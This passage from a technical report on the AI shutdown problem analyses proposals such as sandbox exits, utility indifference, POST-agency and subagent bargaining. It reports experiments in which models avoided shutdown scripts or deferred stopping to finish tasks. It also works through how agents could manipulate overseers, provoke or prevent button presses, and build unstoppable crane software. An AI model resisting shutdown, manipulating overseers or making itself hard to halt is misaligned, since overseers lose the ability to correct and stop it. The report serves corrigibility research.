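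- (a) an AI with the scores on the exit list, or higher ones, can get out of the inner sandbox;
- (b) developers will at some point try an AI with scores between the exit list and the dangerous list, and will finish evaluating it before they try more powerful ones;
- (c) that AI will immediately get out and press the button;
- (d) the developers will then immediately stop creating stronger AIs.

From these assumptions he derives an informal theorem that developers will never create a dangerous AI. The proof supposes, for contradiction, that they did create one. By (b), they had already tried an AI with scores between the two lists. By (a), that AI could get out, and by (c), it did so and pressed the button. By (d), the developers then created nothing stronger, so they cannot have created the dangerous AI.

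Suppose an AI needs a persuasion score of 5 to solve the puzzles and 8 to manipulate the overseers. Developers try an AI that scores 6, it presses the button, and they stop. If they had jumped from an AI that scored 4 to one that scored 9, assumption (b) would have failed, and the first AI able to solve the puzzles would already have been able to manipulate the overseers.

Conitzer calls these assumptions "rather strong" and says he wrote them down to show how hard it is to make the setup foolproof. Assumption (a) requires designers to anticipate every dangerous capability. The theorem as worded also doesn't cover an AI that is brilliant at persuasion but has the lowest possible score for hacking, because no exit list can have a lower score for every ability.

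On assumption (d), Conitzer's view is hardest to reconcile with the plan to fail safely and try again. He worries that after the AI shuts itself down, its developers will turn it back on and make the exit slightly harder. He thinks this might be reasonable if they had first studied what happened and learned something that made them comfortable proceeding. If they only strengthen the inner sandbox, the failsafe was pointless. Competition could push developers to do this repeatedly, because they lose a useful AI with each shutdown. In the example, they might raise the score needed for the exit from 5 to 6, then to 7, then to 9. An AI with a score of 8 could then manipulate the overseers but not reach the button, so the first premise would hold again for the very agents that the design was supposed to let out.

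The exit can cause trouble even if nobody strengthens it. The AI might spend its time looking for a way out instead of working. Conitzer expects that designers can make it best for the AI, after a short attempt, to give up for a good while and work. He also worries that people might come to depend on an AI that then finds the exit after years of service, so he prefers puzzles that an AI will solve either immediately or never.

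### Agents for which death is worth more than life

Both proposals draw on an older result about reinforcement learning, in which an agent receives a numerical reward at each step and tries to collect as much as possible. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies AIXI, a theoretical agent that can learn any computable environment, and related agents. The paper defines death as the point at which an agent permanently stops observing and acting.

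AIXI's model of the world uses probabilities that can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the agent's chance of dying, so if the probabilities of everything it might observe next add up to 0.97, its chance of dying is 0.03. They prove that an agent with such a model behaves as if death were a state in which it received a reward of 0 forever, even though nobody programmed that reward into it.

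Martin and colleagues prove that if rewards are never negative, an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death whenever it has an option of positive value. If all rewards are negative, it takes an action that leads to certain death whenever one is available. Suppose each step gives a reward of 0.6. Living then has a value above 0, so the agent stays alive. If we subtract 1 from every reward, each step gives −0.4, and death becomes the best outcome. Adding a constant to every utility normally doesn't change an agent's choices, as with Mr Smith's cars, but it can here because the value of death stays at 0.

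Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a tripwire, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became competent enough, without anyone having to specify in advance what counts as too competent. Goldstein and Robinson mention negative rewards as a possible way to stop an AI from learning to care about the shutdown button instead of shutdown itself.

This result doesn't answer the warning about deliberate harm, because it assumes that the first premise is false. The agent has an action that kills it, and the model contains no overseers whom it might provoke. Martin and colleagues recognise that a suicidal agent would be a safety risk and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself is a significant design challenge. They also prove a theorem that may make this challenge harder. As AIXI survives, its estimate of the chance of death on its actual path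 goes to zero, however risky that path is, because it never observes its own death. Martin and colleagues do not apply this theorem to an agent that seeks death. If it applies, an agent that survived its first attempts might lose confidence in the methods it had tried and turn to others.

### Experiments on stopping

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have given a model shutdown as its goal. The closest experiments test whether models stop when told to.

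*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu et al., 2026) inserted requests to stop into recorded sessions of AI agents working on software and other computer tasks. Each model could check whether a request came from a trusted operator. The study ran 63,000 tests on seven models, using 150 tasks or sessions, six wordings of the request and ten places to insert it in each session. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% on recorded conversations with developers. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest failure rate on any one set, at 11.7%.

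Thorstad describes an earlier test by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, in which three leading models avoided a shutdown script in 88% to 95% of runs. He doesn't find this surprising, since the models had been told to finish a list of maths problems and had no reason to think that shutdown would do more than interrupt them. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) comes slightly closer to a shutdown goal. It describes attempts to shift a small model's answers from "keep" to "stop" in invented shutdown scenarios by altering its internal activity. But accepting shutdown more often doesn't by itself mean that a model has a goal of being shut down.

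These experiments bear on Conitzer's assumption (c), that an AI able to reach the button will press it immediately. He suggests that a language model trained to complete every objective might postpone its shutdown to finish the secondary task, even if its instructions put shutdown first. Biyani and colleagues observed similar behavior in models without a shutdown goal. In one test, Kimi K3 verified that a request to stop was genuine and then asked to defer stopping because it had not submitted its finished work. In about a quarter of the refusals and delays in the developer conversations, the model explained that the task took priority. Biyani and colleagues caution that such explanations do not establish a model's motivation.

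An experiment on provocation would need a different design, in which the model prefers shutdown but cannot reach the shutdown button, and a simulated overseer presses it in response to damage. Researchers could then vary how readily the overseer presses the button and measure whether the model does more damage when the overseer is slower to respond.

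## Making the agent indifferent to the button, and the manipulation that remains

Utility indifference keeps the value to the agent the same whether or not the button is pressed, so the agent gains nothing by forging reports or dropping pallets. Stuart Armstrong devised it, and *Corrigibility*, which he wrote with Soares and colleagues, tests a variation of it against the paper's five conditions.

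### The correction term

The simplest version sets s, the value of shutdown after a press, equal to the highest U_N the agent could reach with the button unpressed. In the warehouse, that is 10, the value of an honest week. The less utility the agent gives up to manipulate, the closer the two values have to be.

A fixed s also goes out of date. If the warehouse wins a contract that makes a week worth 15, an agent with s at 10 will want to prevent a press. If a fire reduces the week to 3, it will want to cause one. Soares and colleagues therefore replace the constant with a correction term, f, that depends on the agent's first action, a1:

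U = U_N if nobody presses

U = U_S + f(a1) if the overseers press

f(a1) = E[U_N | no press, a1] − E[U_S | press, a1]

Here E[U_N | no press, a1] is the expected value of U_N after a1, given that nobody presses the button. This part is a bonus that compensates the agent for the work it would have done without a press, so the agent has no reason to prevent one. The part after the minus sign is a penalty that cancels whatever the agent expects to get from U_S, so the agent has no reason to cause a press.

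The next table applies the correction to the earlier example with shutdown worth 12, where dropping pallets was the agent's best action.

| First action | U_N if nobody presses | U_S after a press | Correction | Corrected value, pressed or not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 10 | 12 | −2 | 10 |
| Forged fault report | 8 | 12 | −4 | 8 |
| Dropped pallets | 0 | 12 | −12 | 0 |

The chance of a press no longer affects the score, and honest work scores highest. The correction doesn't depend on the agent's second action, so after a press the agent takes the action with the highest U_S, which is to shut down.

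Before the overseers decide, the agent behaves exactly like one that pursues U_N and believes nobody will press the button. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) explains a similar effect with a bet. Suppose an agent receives a fixed reward whenever a coin lands heads, regardless of what it has staked. It will bet on tails at any odds, even if it knows the coin is fair, because it can't lose anything on heads.

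### Managing the news

Suppose a warehouse project is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0. If the agent leaves the button alone, the project has an expected value of 5. But the agent could build a device that presses the button whenever the project turns out to be worth 0. The button then stays unpressed only when the project is worth 10, so the expected value of U_N given no press rises from 5 to 10. The correction term raises the agent's utility in the pressed case to 10 as well, so its overall expected utility is 10, and it will give up almost 5 in value to build the device.

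The device does not help the project, which still fails half the time. Soares and colleagues give this example with a coin toss and a tiny mechanical arm. They say the agent is "managing the news", because it treats a commitment to press the button after bad news as if the commitment prevented the news.

The same reasoning can make an agent reckless. If it could choose between a guaranteed payoff of 10 and a one-in-a-hundred chance of 100, it would take the gamble and arrange a button press after every loss. Conversely, if the overseers tend to press the button after something the agent regards as very good news, the agent has an incentive to change the overseers so that they stop.

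An agent that can't reach the button might commit itself to doing damage whenever things go badly, so that the overseers press the button. For example, the warehouse agent could program its cranes to drop pallets if the project fails. So the correction term removes the incentive for provocation in the table above but creates a new one that depends on whether the news is good or bad.

### Cutting the link between the news and the button

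Once the agent has built the device, an unpressed button is good evidence that the project succeeded, but it doesn't cause that success. Soares and colleagues suggest that reasoning about what the button would cause, instead of what it is evidence for, might solve the problem. They leave the details to future work.

The do() operation is one way to reason like this. The agent imagines that someone outside the situation has set the button to "unpressed", whatever the device would have done. The project still has an even chance of success, so it is worth 5 with or without the device, and the agent has no reason to pay for the device.

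The designer has to be careful about where to make this change. The following calculation is derived from the formula and is not a published result. Suppose the designer uses do() only in the bonus. With the device, the agent gets 10 in the half of cases where the button stays unpressed and 5 in the half where the device presses it, for an average of 7.5. The agent would therefore still give up almost 2.5 to have the device. To bring the average down to 5, the designer could use do() to value the unpressed case too, or make the correction depend on how the project actually turned out, so that a press after a failure gives the agent the 0 it would have had anyway.

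Armstrong and O'Rourke state a more general requirement. They call an event "unriggable" if nothing the agent does can change its probability, and they want rewards to depend only on unriggable events. In their example, a robot at a concert venue is supposed to give wristbands to adults at the door, and it later earns a reward for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. The robot gives everyone a wristband, because this earns it an average of 0.99 per guest, compared with about 0.50 if it gave them only to guests who look like adults.

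Their remedy, the "causal counterfactual", counts the drinks reward only for the 1% of guests whose ID a human checks at random. The robot can't influence who those guests are, so it gives wristbands only to people it believes are adults.

The remedy also requires that whether a case counts not depend on how much reward is available in it. This rules out the warehouse device, which makes the unpressed case occur only when the project succeeds. But the method works only if some events are beyond the agent's influence. If an agent could guarantee either a press or no press, the method would have no suitable unriggable events to use.

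### Neglect of the button and of successors

An indifferent agent also has no reason to stay stoppable. Suppose it is choosing software for the cranes. One version halts safely after a press and gives a week worth 9.9. The other gives a week worth 10 but never halts, which is worth −1,000 under U_S. With the second version, the correction term after a press is 10 + 1,000, so the agent gets 10 whether or not anyone presses, and it chooses that version.

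Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the gain in U_N and however large the loss in U_S. They consider it harder to fix than managing the news, because the technique works by compensating the agent for a press. An agent that acts exactly like a U_N maximiser before a press must take the extra 0.1. For the same reason, if the wire to the button came loose, the agent wouldn't spend a minute reattaching it.

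The agent might not preserve the correction. Armstrong and O'Rourke use a similar term to move an agent smoothly from one goal to another, and they observe that the agent would lose nothing in expectation by deleting it. They suggest cancelling slightly less than the full reward from the new goal, so that the agent has a small reason to keep the term.

*Human Control* describes causal indifference, a variant Taylor proposed in 2016 that does give the agent a reason to prepare for shutdown. The agent assigns fixed weights to worlds in which the instruction to shut down arrives and worlds in which it doesn't. It ignores any effect its own actions could have on how likely those worlds are.

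If a press gets a weight of 10% and a safe halt is worth 10, the software that halts scores 0.9 × 9.9 + 0.1 × 10, or 9.91. The software that never halts scores −91. But if U_S assigned 9.5 to a failure to halt instead of −1,000, the software that never halts would score higher, at 9.95. The scale of U_S matters again, so the designer has to decide how much work to give up to make the cranes stop.

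### A balance that small changes upset

The match between the two values is also fragile. Thornley's second theorem in *The shutdown problem* applies to agents whose preferences meet three conditions. They are complete, so for any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or values both exactly equally. They are transitive, so an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, and likewise for ties. And the agent's ranking of two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available.

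The reasoning is the same as for the poor week and the good week in the first section. If such an agent has no preference between being shut down early with 3 facts discovered and being shut down late with 4, then making either outcome even slightly better or worse, for example by adding one fact, gives it a preference.

Thornley's example shows how rarely an agent lacks a preference between an early and a late shutdown. His agent discovers between 0 and 5 facts and is shut down either early or late, so there are 36 pairs of one early and one late outcome. If the agent always prefers more facts when the timing is the same, it can lack a preference in at most 6 of those pairs. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to cause or prevent the pressing of the button.

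Utility indifference gets around the theorem by violating the third condition. Suppose the agent's best available week is worth 10, so shutdown is also worth 10. If a week worth 12 becomes available, the value of shutdown rises to 12, and the agent prefers shutdown to the week worth 10, although neither outcome has changed. The agent stays indifferent to the button only while the correction keeps the value of shutdown equal to that of the best available week. Armstrong's proposal specifies the utility function but includes no method for training an agent to have it, and an agent that learned the correction slightly wrong could start trying to cause or prevent a button press.

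### Agents with no preference about when they stop

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, gives up completeness instead. He calls an agent's possible life a trajectory, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. Under his condition, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), the agent has preferences between many trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. It might prefer 500 parcels by Friday to 400 by Friday, but have no preference between 500 by Friday and a million by the following Friday.

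No improvement can remove this lack of preference, so the designer doesn't need to balance anything. Thornley defines it behaviourally, as picking at random when given a direct choice between two such trajectories. He argues that a capable agent never faces that choice in practice, because it can't be certain when shutdown will come, and so each action leaves every trajectory length possible and changes only the odds. This matters because an agent that chose at random whether to resist shutdown would be alarming.

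He also assumes that an agent with no preference between several outcomes won't sacrifice anything to make one of them more likely. If you had no favourite among the ice-cream flavours on a prize wheel, you wouldn't bribe the seller to bias the spin. Together with POST, this assumption gives a property he calls Neutrality, which means that the agent never sacrifices anything to shift probability between trajectory lengths. His example is an agent that cares only about paperclips and can resist shutdown by giving up one paperclip.

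| Action | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down late | Chance of late shutdown | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist shutdown. A neutral agent compares the actions one column at a time. Allowing shutdown gives one more paperclip in both columns, so the agent allows it. The same argument applies to seeking shutdown. Dropping pallets loses parcels however long the agent runs, so a neutral warehouse agent wouldn't drop them to get the shutdown button pressed.

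An agent that is indifferent to the button might still drop pallets for some other reason. Thornley imagines an agent that can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing, where stealing makes early shutdown 99% likely. The agent steals because $2 is better than $1 however long it runs, and it ignores the effect on its chance of being shut down. He replies that people can then shut the agent down and retrain it to care about not stealing. This is less reassuring when the agent operates cranes, since it could do much more damage before people shut it down.

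Thornley acknowledges that a neutral agent can also manage the news. In his example, an agent is equally likely to get good or bad news. After bad news, it will earn nothing more and shut down at the fourth step. After good news, it will probably be shut down at the third step, but if it survives until the fourth it will earn another $3. The agent can build a robot in advance that resists shutdown only after good news. This raises its expected earnings, given shutdown at the fourth step, from $2.50 to about $3.33. Its earnings given shutdown at the third step stay at $2, so it builds the robot. Thornley notes that this can happen even if the agent reasons causally about its actions, because the agent only has to evaluate each possible shutdown time separately.

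He doesn't expect this to cause much trouble in practice. The agent has to bind itself before the news arrives, because afterwards it wouldn't give up anything to resist shutdown. Binding itself also takes resources. But a warehouse agent that already writes the software for its cranes might need only a few extra lines of code to do this.

Successor agents pose a similar problem. Thornley points out that an agent's easiest way to make new agents is to copy itself, and that exact copies would be neutral too. Making a capable agent that isn't neutral would probably require a training process that people could notice. This seems plausible for copies, but if the agent writes software to run a crane, that software isn't a copy, and Neutrality gives the agent no particular reason to make it stoppable.

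The proposal includes a training method that gives an agent less reward for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length. The agent can't observe or remember its earlier choices, so its best policy is to randomise. Thorstad describes tests in simple grid worlds where agents collect coins and can press a button that makes the game last longer. The researchers measure whether an agent chooses each length equally often and how well it collects coins given the length it gets. Thornley reports that the method worked well in an earlier test on simple agents. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extends the work to language models. However, choosing randomly between game lengths is very different from leaving overseers alone, and inferring the second from the first relies on Thornley's further assumptions.

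### An indifferent coalition with members that still want a press

These proposals concern agents with no internal members, and applying them to a coalition is this report's inference, not a published result. Suppose a week without a button press is worth 10 to the task member and 3 to the shutdown member, and a week with a press is worth 4 and 9. The shutdown member gains 6 from a press, and it can veto any of the coalition's work. A designer who looked only at the total would still call the coalition indifferent, because both weeks add up to 13. The coalition also looks indifferent under the veto rule, because each member would block a swap that made it worse off.

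The designer could correct the shutdown member's utility by setting k, the value of a week without a press, equal to the value the member expects after a press. The member would then want stoppable cranes, because its whole score would depend on how well shutdown goes after a press. But it could also raise its score by influencing when the button is pressed. If shutdown is worth 10 when the cranes are empty and 0 when they are carrying pallets, the member gains by preventing presses while they are loaded, because this raises the expected value of shutdown given a press, and k rises with it. The overseers might then be unable to stop the cranes when the cranes are most dangerous. Wentworth and Lorell try to avoid incentives like this by having each member reason about the button with the do() operation.

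## How a veto lets one member hold up the others until it gets shutdown

If the coalition can turn itself off, the shutdown member doesn't need the overseers to press the button. Suppose the warehouse agent can shut down whenever both members agree. The shutdown member can then refuse to let the agent work unless the task member accepts some chance of shutdown.

### A member that is content to do nothing

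A shutdown member that can't do better than the default would never bargain. It "would just always veto and be quite happy doing nothing" (*A Shutdown Problem Proposal*). The task member has nothing to offer it, so it isn't holding out for a concession. Wentworth and Lorell exclude this case by assuming that the default is not the best outcome for either member.

The following example uses invented numbers to test whether that assumption is enough. What follows from them is a derivation from Nash's rule and not a published result. Each week the warehouse agent can do one of three things:

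| Outcome | Task member's utility | Shutdown member's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 10 | 2 |
| Shut down for the week | 0 | 10 |
| Do nothing (the default) | 1 | 5 |

The shutdown member's goal is for the agent to be off. Doing nothing achieves half of that goal, since the cranes stand still but the agent's programs keep running. An idle agent also achieves a little of the task member's goal, because the stock records stay online.

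Each member would veto the other's favourite. Work gives the shutdown member 2 when a veto would give it 5, and certain shutdown gives the task member 0 when a veto would give it 1. But both might accept a lottery in which the agent shuts down with probability q and works otherwise. Its expected utility is:

task member: 10 × (1 − q) + 0 × q = 10 − 10q

shutdown member: 2 × (1 − q) + 10 × q = 2 + 8q

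The task member consents if 10 − 10q is at least 1, which means that q is at most 0.9. The shutdown member consents if 2 + 8q is at least 5, which means that q is at least 0.375. Anywhere between those limits, both members do at least as well as they would after a veto. The Nash solution with equal weights maximises the product of their gains over the default:

(9 − 10q) × (8q − 3)

This product is zero at both limits and peaks halfway between them, at q = 0.6375. The task member then expects 3.625 and the shutdown member 7.1. So an agent built to move parcels is off almost two weeks out of three. If each shutdown were permanent and the members struck the same bargain every week, the agent would have less than a 5% chance of still running after three weeks.

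The result is this bad partly because the members have only two alternatives to the default. Suppose they could also run the agent just for the busiest hours, which would move most of the parcels while leaving the agent off for most of the week. If this plan were worth 7 to the task member and 8 to the shutdown member, their gains over the default would be 6 and 3, and they would choose it without any lottery. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) applies Nash's rule to a person unsure which moral theory is right, and likewise finds that with more options available, the solution more often gives each side a large part of what it could hope for.

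### How the default and the weights change the bargain

The disagreement point rules out some agreements. It also puts a party with little to gain from agreement in a stronger position, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out. In the warehouse, a shutdown member that likes doing nothing benefits in both ways. In the next table, only the default's value to that member changes.

| Default's value to the shutdown member | Lowest q it accepts | Nash solution, equal weights | Nash solution, task member's weight 0.9 |
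|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.325 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.375 | 0.6375 | 0.4275 |
| 8 | 0.75 | 0.825 | 0.765 |
| 10 | 1 | no agreement | no agreement |

The shutdown member insists on certain shutdown when the default, doing nothing, is worth 10 to it, and the task member vetoes that. Agreement is also impossible at some lower values. The task member never accepts a q above 0.9, so the shutdown member can get at most 9.2 from an agreement. If the default is worth 9.5, the shutdown member does better by refusing, and the agent never does any work. This happens even though the proposal's assumption holds, since the default isn't the shutdown member's best outcome.

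The last column shows how little the agent may gain if the task member has most of the bargaining power, as Wentworth and Lorell prefer. In the original example, q falls steadily as the task member's weight rises, from 0.6375 at a weight of 0.5 to 0.4275 at 0.9 and about 0.38 at 0.99. It never goes below 0.375, because at any lower value the shutdown member prefers its veto. Even a designer who gives the task member all the weight gets an agent that shuts down in three weeks out of eight. To go lower, the designer has to change the default or the utilities. (In the full proposal the members also make fixed assumptions about the button, which gives them other things to trade.)

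Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find it unclear where the disagreement point should be for moral theories, because the theories don't really negotiate and nothing in particular happens if they fail to agree. The designer of a coalition does decide what happens if its members fail to agree, and so can choose among the disagreement points that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest. One is "doing nothing", and another gives each member the worst utility it could get from any available option. If the options are work and shutdown, this is 0 for the task member and 2 for the shutdown member. The chance of shutdown then equals the shutdown member's weight, which is 0.5 with equal weights, or 0.1 if the task member's weight is 0.9. A.H. (2024) implicitly makes a similar choice in *Nash Bargaining between Subagents doesn't solve the Shutdown Problem*, by multiplying utilities that run from 0 to 1 without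 subtracting a disagreement utility.

They also consider a "random dictator", which picks one member at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and lets it choose alone. If the task member has a weight of 0.9, this default is worth 9 to it and 2.8 to the shutdown member. The only lottery both then accept is q = 0.1, so neither can gain by holding out. But after nine in ten disagreements, nobody can veto what the task member does, and it might install crane software that nobody can halt.

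### Demands beyond the Nash solution

Nash's rule gives the agreement the members would reach if they met his conditions, but it doesn't make them follow it. Any member with a true veto can threaten to veto everything, however the designer allocates bargaining power. The commenter on *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* who raised this threat adds that a member with suitable beliefs about how the others would respond will think the threat worthwhile.

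In the warehouse example, the shutdown member can expect to gain by holding out even when it will probably fail. Suppose the task member has nine tenths of the weight and offers q = 0.4275, as Nash's rule recommends. This offer is worth 5.42 to the shutdown member, only 0.42 more than the default. If the shutdown member demands the equal-weights solution, it gets 7.1 when the task member gives in and 5 when the talks collapse. The demand has the higher expected value if its chance of success is above 0.42 / 2.1, or 20%. Demanding a q of nearly 0.9 needs a chance of only about 10%.

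With equal weights, the shutdown member starts from 7.1 and has more to lose, so demanding nearly 0.9 would be worthwhile only if the chance of success were above about 50%. Weighting the bargain towards the task member is meant to keep the agent working, but it also leaves the shutdown member with less to lose if a threat fails.

The task member may not believe the threat. If it refuses and repeats its offer of 0.4275, the shutdown member loses 0.42 by carrying out the veto, so it would give in if it maximises expected utility. The shutdown member would veto any offer below 0.375, because the default is then better for it. It might also carry out the threat if the members bargain every week. It loses 0.42 by refusing one offer, but if that persuades the task member to concede the equal-weights solution from then on, it gains 1.68 in every later week.

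A third way to make a threat believable is to remove one's own option of giving in. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) describes a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying more would then leave him worse off than not buying. A seller who can see this has to take $16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling concludes that the power to constrain an opponent may depend on the power to bind oneself.

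The coalition needs such devices to carry out any lottery between work and shutdown, because unless the members bind themselves in advance, one of them will veto whichever result is drawn. If the draw is "work", the shutdown member gets 5 by vetoing and 2 by letting the agent work. If it is "shut down", the task member gets 1 by vetoing and 0 by accepting. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agent contains the machinery for binding contracts. If that machinery also enforces one-sided promises, it enforces threats such as "I will veto anything below 0.85".

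A designer could try to separate the two by enforcing only contracts that both members sign. This would help, but the shutdown member could still make Schelling's bet if there were a third member to bet with. A comment on the proposal suggests adding such a member for other reasons, a trader that cares only about making money in the agent's internal betting markets. The shutdown member could sign a contract with the trader under which the shutdown member loses heavily if it accepts less than 0.85. Schelling notes that the opponent can counter this tactic by offering the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. The task member could do the same with the trader unless the rules kept them apart.

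### Races to commit first

If both members can bind themselves, each has a reason to do it before the other. Schelling imagines a culture in which everyone treats "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If both sides know each other's limits, the first to make a firm offer wins, because the other can only accept or refuse it. In the warehouse, the shutdown member would commit to a q just below 0.9 and the task member to one just above 0.375. The agent is therefore off for about 90% of weeks if the shutdown member commits first, and about 38% if the task member does.

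Both members might commit before either hears about the other's commitment. Schelling illustrates this with offers by letter, which bind the sender when signed but reach the other side later. If the letters cross, there is no sale. If this happens in the warehouse, the members get the default, worth 1 and 5 to them, instead of the Nash solution, worth 3.625 and 7.1.

Kokotajlo (2019) generalises the problem in *The Commitment Races problem*. He considers agents that choose purely by expected consequences and so ignore whether a threat created their present situation. Such agents make threats when they expect the victim to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves. Each therefore wants to commit before it learns what the others have committed to, even though all of them would do better to learn more first. Concern for reputation usually keeps people from rushing to commit in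 this way. But Kokotajlo expects advanced AI systems to commit more easily than people, since they could bind themselves to a promise by altering their own code.

His example of a race that ends badly involves two systems that both aim to be fair. Each commits to punishing anyone who demands more than a fair share, but one defines fairness by the Nash solution and the other by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain it could hope for. In the original warehouse example, both solutions give q = 0.6375. If the default is worth 0 to the shutdown member, the Nash solution is 0.325 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is about 0.395. A task member committed to the first and a shutdown member committed to the second would both keep vetoing forever over a difference of about seven percentage points.

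*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally argued that an artificial superintelligence could avoid the race by not simulating the other party until it had made its own commitment. Its author later found a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and now claims only that a method from the same post can stop a small overlap between two commitments from escalating into disaster. That method might still help with a gap of seven points, but it would help less if the members had committed to 0.375 and 0.9. Others have suggested a compulsory delay before any commitment becomes binding, during which each party can see what the others have done and withdraw. This idea suits a coalition better than most settings because one designer builds the whole negotiating system, but a delay could set off races of its own.

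Unreliable commitments can make matters worse. Suppose each member's demand holds with some probability and otherwise lapses, which frees the member to accept any offer it prefers to the default. If both demand 0.6375, both get it. If the shutdown member instead demands nearly 0.9 and its demand holds, it gets nothing above the default when the task member's demand also holds, and almost 4.2 above it when the task member's demand lapses. Demanding 0.6375 would give it 2.1 above the default in either case, so the higher demand is better if demands lapse more than half the time. The same calculation applies to the task member, so when commitments are this unreliable, each member has reason to demand more and bet that the other's demand will lapse.

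This one-round calculation is not a published result, but it fits the literature. Miettinen and Vanberg (2025), in *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining*, describe an earlier model by Crawford in which two parties both make aggressive, incompatible commitments if those commitments are unlikely enough to hold. Their own model has three or more players who must all agree on how to divide a fixed sum. Before each round, every player can declare a minimum share, which becomes binding with a given probability. One stable pattern of play always involves delay, with everyone making the most aggressive demand and hoping that nobody else's becomes binding. If commitments rarely hold, every stable pattern of the kind they study is wasteful. The problem gets worse with more players.

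The extended version of the Wentworth and Lorell proposal has one member for each time at which someone could first press the button, so the number of members matters. A commenter on the proposal worries about going further and giving every possible instruction its own member with a veto, which would require exponentially many members. With that many, even a small chance of a veto from each would make a veto almost certain. If 100 members each independently veto 5% of plans, fewer than one plan in a hundred survives.

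### Changing the default or paying for consent

The most direct fix is to make the default less attractive to the shutdown member. If the default is worth 2 or less to it, it will accept a week of ordinary work with no chance of shutdown, and the weights can bring q close to zero. But the default also determines which plans the veto blocks. A shutdown member that gets 0 from the default would consent to crane software that is almost impossible to halt, as long as it valued that software at 0 or more. The designer would also have to build a default that is bad for shutdown, such as cranes that keep moving after a disagreement, and the overseers would face that outcome whenever the members failed to agree.

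A default that is about as good for the shutdown member as ordinary work might be more promising, such as repeating the last routine that both members approved. Suppose this is worth 8 to the task member and 2 to the shutdown member. The task member then rejects any q above 0.2, and the Nash solution is 0.1 with equal weights and 0.02 with nine tenths of the weight on the task member. The shutdown member still vetoes anything that would make the agent harder to turn off than the routine does. This default works only if the routine stays safe as circumstances change. For example, repeating last week's crane movements after a shelf has collapsed would be worse than doing nothing.

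The members may also try to change the default themselves. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) extended his theory to situations involving threats. In the warehouse, if the shutdown member could take the stock records offline whenever the agent was idle, the default would be worth 0 to the task member, and the equal-weights solution would rise from 0.6375 to 0.6875. Similarly, the task member could gain by making idleness worse for the shutdown member. A veto prevents either from doing this alone, but plans that both accept this week will often affect the value of doing nothing next week.

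Another suggestion keeps "do nothing" as the default and adds a second action, which is to do nothing and give the shutdown member a bonus of 1. Even a member that is content with doing nothing can then bargain for something better than the default. In the case where the default was worth 10 and no agreement existed, the new action is worth 1 to the task member and 11 to the shutdown member. The members can now trade some weeks of work for weeks of idleness with the bonus.

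If the agent works with probability t, the shutdown member's expected utility is 11 − 9t, and it consents only if this is at least 10. So the agent works at most one week in nine, and under the Nash solution with equal weights it works one week in eighteen. The bonus formally satisfies the assumption that the default is nobody's best outcome, but the agent is still idle almost all the time. In the original example, where the default is worth 5, a bonus of 1 changes nothing, because both members already prefer the lotteries between work and shutdown to idleness plus the bonus, which is worth 6.

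A bonus of 72 would raise the upper limit to nine weeks in ten. But the shutdown member would then care far more about the bonus than about being off. It would agree to crane software that nobody could halt, which is worth 0 to it, in return for an idle week with the bonus about one week in eight. The bonus would therefore lead the member to accept the plans it was there to block.

### Weakening the veto

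The commenter who described the threats also lists possible fixes, starting with vetoes that work only some of the time. Suppose the shutdown member's veto works half the time, and the agent carries out the work otherwise. Vetoing work then gives the shutdown member 3.5 on average instead of 5, and gives the task member 5.5 instead of 1. The shutdown member accepts any q above 0.1875, the task member accepts any q below 0.45, and the equal-weights solution is about 0.32. All three figures are half what they were, and in general they fall in proportion to the chance that the veto works.

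Making the veto probabilistic reduces the shutdown member's power to hold out, but it reduces the protection by the same proportion. If the task member proposes crane software that never halts, the software gets through half the time. If the task member can propose it again after each veto, the software has a 97% chance of getting through within five attempts. The task member can also threaten to propose the software if the shutdown member rejects ordinary work. The commenter thinks probabilistic vetoes break the proposal and leave the strategic problems in place, which seems right.

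Miettinen and Vanberg find a cleaner remedy for delay in their model. If agreement needs the consent of all players but one, no stable pattern of the kind they study involves delay. Whoever makes a proposal leaves out the player who demands the most, so the players compete to demand less. In a coalition of two, this rule would require only one member's consent, so the task member could do as it liked. In a larger coalition, the shutdown member would often demand the most, and the others would leave it out exactly when it objected most strongly.

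### Changing what members can compute or believe

The commenter's next idea is to make a member's bargaining power depend on the computing power it can use. The commenter expects this to make everything more chaotic and notes that it drops the proposal's assumption that both members reason very well. It also doesn't weaken the veto, which is the source of the problem. The shutdown member needs almost no computing power to veto a plan, so the lowest q it accepts stays at 0.375.

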